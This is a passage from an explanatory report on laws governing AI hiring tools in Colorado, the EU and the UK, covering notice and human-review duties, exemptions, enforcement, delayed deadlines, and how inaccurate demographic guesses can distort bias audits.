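Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to conduct annual impact assessments. The law drew significant criticism from industry and a challenge in federal court, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026.

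On May 14, before the law could take effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It will apply to decisions made from January 1, 2027, unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). Neither law is in force in December 2026, but Colorado's ordinary discrimination law is.

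The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) will require employers to announce that they use an automated hiring tool and, within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, to explain its role in the decision. The applicant can then ask where the data came from, correct errors in it and request human review, which the employer must provide as far as is commercially reasonable.

The right to correct data doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores. Maria could correct a wrong employment date, but not a ten-point deduction for a gap that really happened. Human review would help her more. The reviewer must have training, authority to change the decision and enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. The reviewer also must not simply default to the software's answer, which may be hard to avoid given how closely participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment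 followed the AI.

#### The exemption for summaries

Colorado's law comes closest to exempting some grounded tools. It excludes the use of software to summarise or organise information for human review, as long as the software produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. The exclusion doesn't depend on where the information comes from, so grounding a scoring tool doesn't exempt it, and a summarising tool might qualify even if it also used outside information.

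A summary that mentions women's career gaps more often than men's could affect a recruiter's choice without scoring anyone. The exemption would still apply, because it is based on the assumption that a summary without a score has little influence. Maria then wouldn't receive the new law's notice, although she could still bring a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

When a covered tool leads to unlawful discrimination, a court can divide fault between the employer and the developer. The developer is liable only if the employer used the tool as the developer intended, marketed or configured it. Employers and developers generally can't use a contract to make the other party pay for discrimination they caused themselves. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its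 Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement.

#### Has the federal government overridden these laws?

No federal override of state AI laws seems to have taken effect. President Trump issued an executive order on December 11, 2025, the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge these laws, and the White House published a proposal in March 2026. According to GLACIS (2026), a vendor's guide, only Congress or a court can override a state law, and neither had done so by June. Colorado's own legislature repealed its 2024 act. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group, still described state and local regulators as "accelerating efforts" to regulate AI in employment.

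### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies software for recruitment and selection as high-risk, including tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates. It makes an exception for some narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the tool profiles people, which includes automatically assessing how well they are likely to perform at work. Software that only copies job titles into fields might qualify for the exception, but a tool that scores résumés almost certainly wouldn't, even if it used only the candidate's own data.

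Developers of high-risk tools will have to ensure that their training and test data is relevant and sufficiently representative. They will also have to check it for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to correct them. Employers will have a similar duty for any input data they control. Unlike grounding, these duties also cover the model's training data. Amazon's developers, for example, would have had to consider how training on ten years of mostly male résumés might bias their tool. The act doesn't set a required impact ratio or list forbidden proxies.

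#### Using sensitive data to find bias

Developers need information about race, religion, health and sexual orientation to test for bias on those grounds, but EU data-protection law restricts its use. The AI Act therefore lets developers of high-risk systems process this information when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic data, wouldn't work, then keep the sensitive data secure and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendment extends the legal basis for such processing. Sex and age aren't in the restricted category, so developers can test for bias by sex or age more easily.

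#### The new date

The duties for hiring tools were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Euronews (2025) listed CV analysis among the affected uses. The EU adopted the delay as Regulation 2026/1744. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes it as the first substantive amendment to the act. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

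The EU AI Act's high-risk duties are now due to apply to employment tools from December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Under the grace period it describes, a tool already on the market by then will generally have to meet those duties only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor that launches a résumé screener in mid-2027 could therefore avoid them for years. The act also applies to companies outside Europe that place AI on the EU market, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes.

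### The UK audit and traits guessed from names

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its data-protection law covers candidates' data whether they supplied it themselves or a company collected it elsewhere. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces that law, audited providers of AI recruitment tools and reported in November 2024 that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected traits. Others inferred candidates' sex or ethnicity from their names or applications instead of asking them.

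The ICO objected that such guesses weren't accurate enough to monitor bias properly, and that companies often made them without a lawful basis or the candidate's knowledge. A simple example shows why accuracy matters. Suppose a tool passes 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.67. The vendor guesses each person's sex from the name and gets a quarter of each sex wrong, regardless of who passed:

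pass rate for people labelled men = (0.75 × 60%) + (0.25 × 40%) = 55%

pass rate for people labelled women = (0.75 × 40%) + (0.25 × 60%) = 45%

measured impact ratio = 45 ÷ 55 = 0.82

The tool now meets the four-fifths threshold in the vendor's audit, even though it hasn't changed. Guesses about sex for common English names are usually more accurate than this, but guesses about ethnicity can be much worse.

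The audit also shows a limit of the phrase "candidate-supplied facts". Maria supplied her name, but not the guess that she is Hispanic. A strict support check should reject that guess in a written summary, but it might never examine the same guess in a hidden database field. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, which the companies accepted in full or in part.

### Employers' objections and critics' objections

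Employers object mainly to vague duties and the cost of complying with different rules in different places. SHRM's collection of comments on the Illinois law notes the lack of guidance on steps such as bias audits and impact assessments, and the Washington Legal Foundation cites the Illinois and New York rules as examples of "compliance complexity". Critics reply that employers can ignore the rules with little risk. Both sides have a point, but how strong each one's case is depends on the rule.

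| Rule | Cost or uncertainty for employers | Weakness in enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | A yearly independent audit, and doubt about when a score weighs enough to require one | The city missed likely violations, and no ratio is too low to publish |
| Illinois | No official guidance on testing or on adequate notice | No required audit, so applicants may have no evidence of an effect |
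| California | Four years of records, and no fixed standard for good testing | Applicants may not know that a tool screened them |
| Connecticut | Detailed notices from October 2027 | Only the attorney general can enforce the notices |
| Colorado | Notices, records and human review | No duty to prevent discrimination, and usually 60 days to fix violations |
| EU | Extensive checks on data and design | Postponed to December 2027, and older tools may escape |

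More precise rules would address some of the employers' complaints but could make it easier to comply without being fair. New York City's formula is precise, for example, but an employer can satisfy it with a ratio measured at the wrong cutoff. Requiring a ratio for each job at the cutoff the employer actually uses would be more informative, but it would cost more, and the results would mean little for jobs with few applicants.
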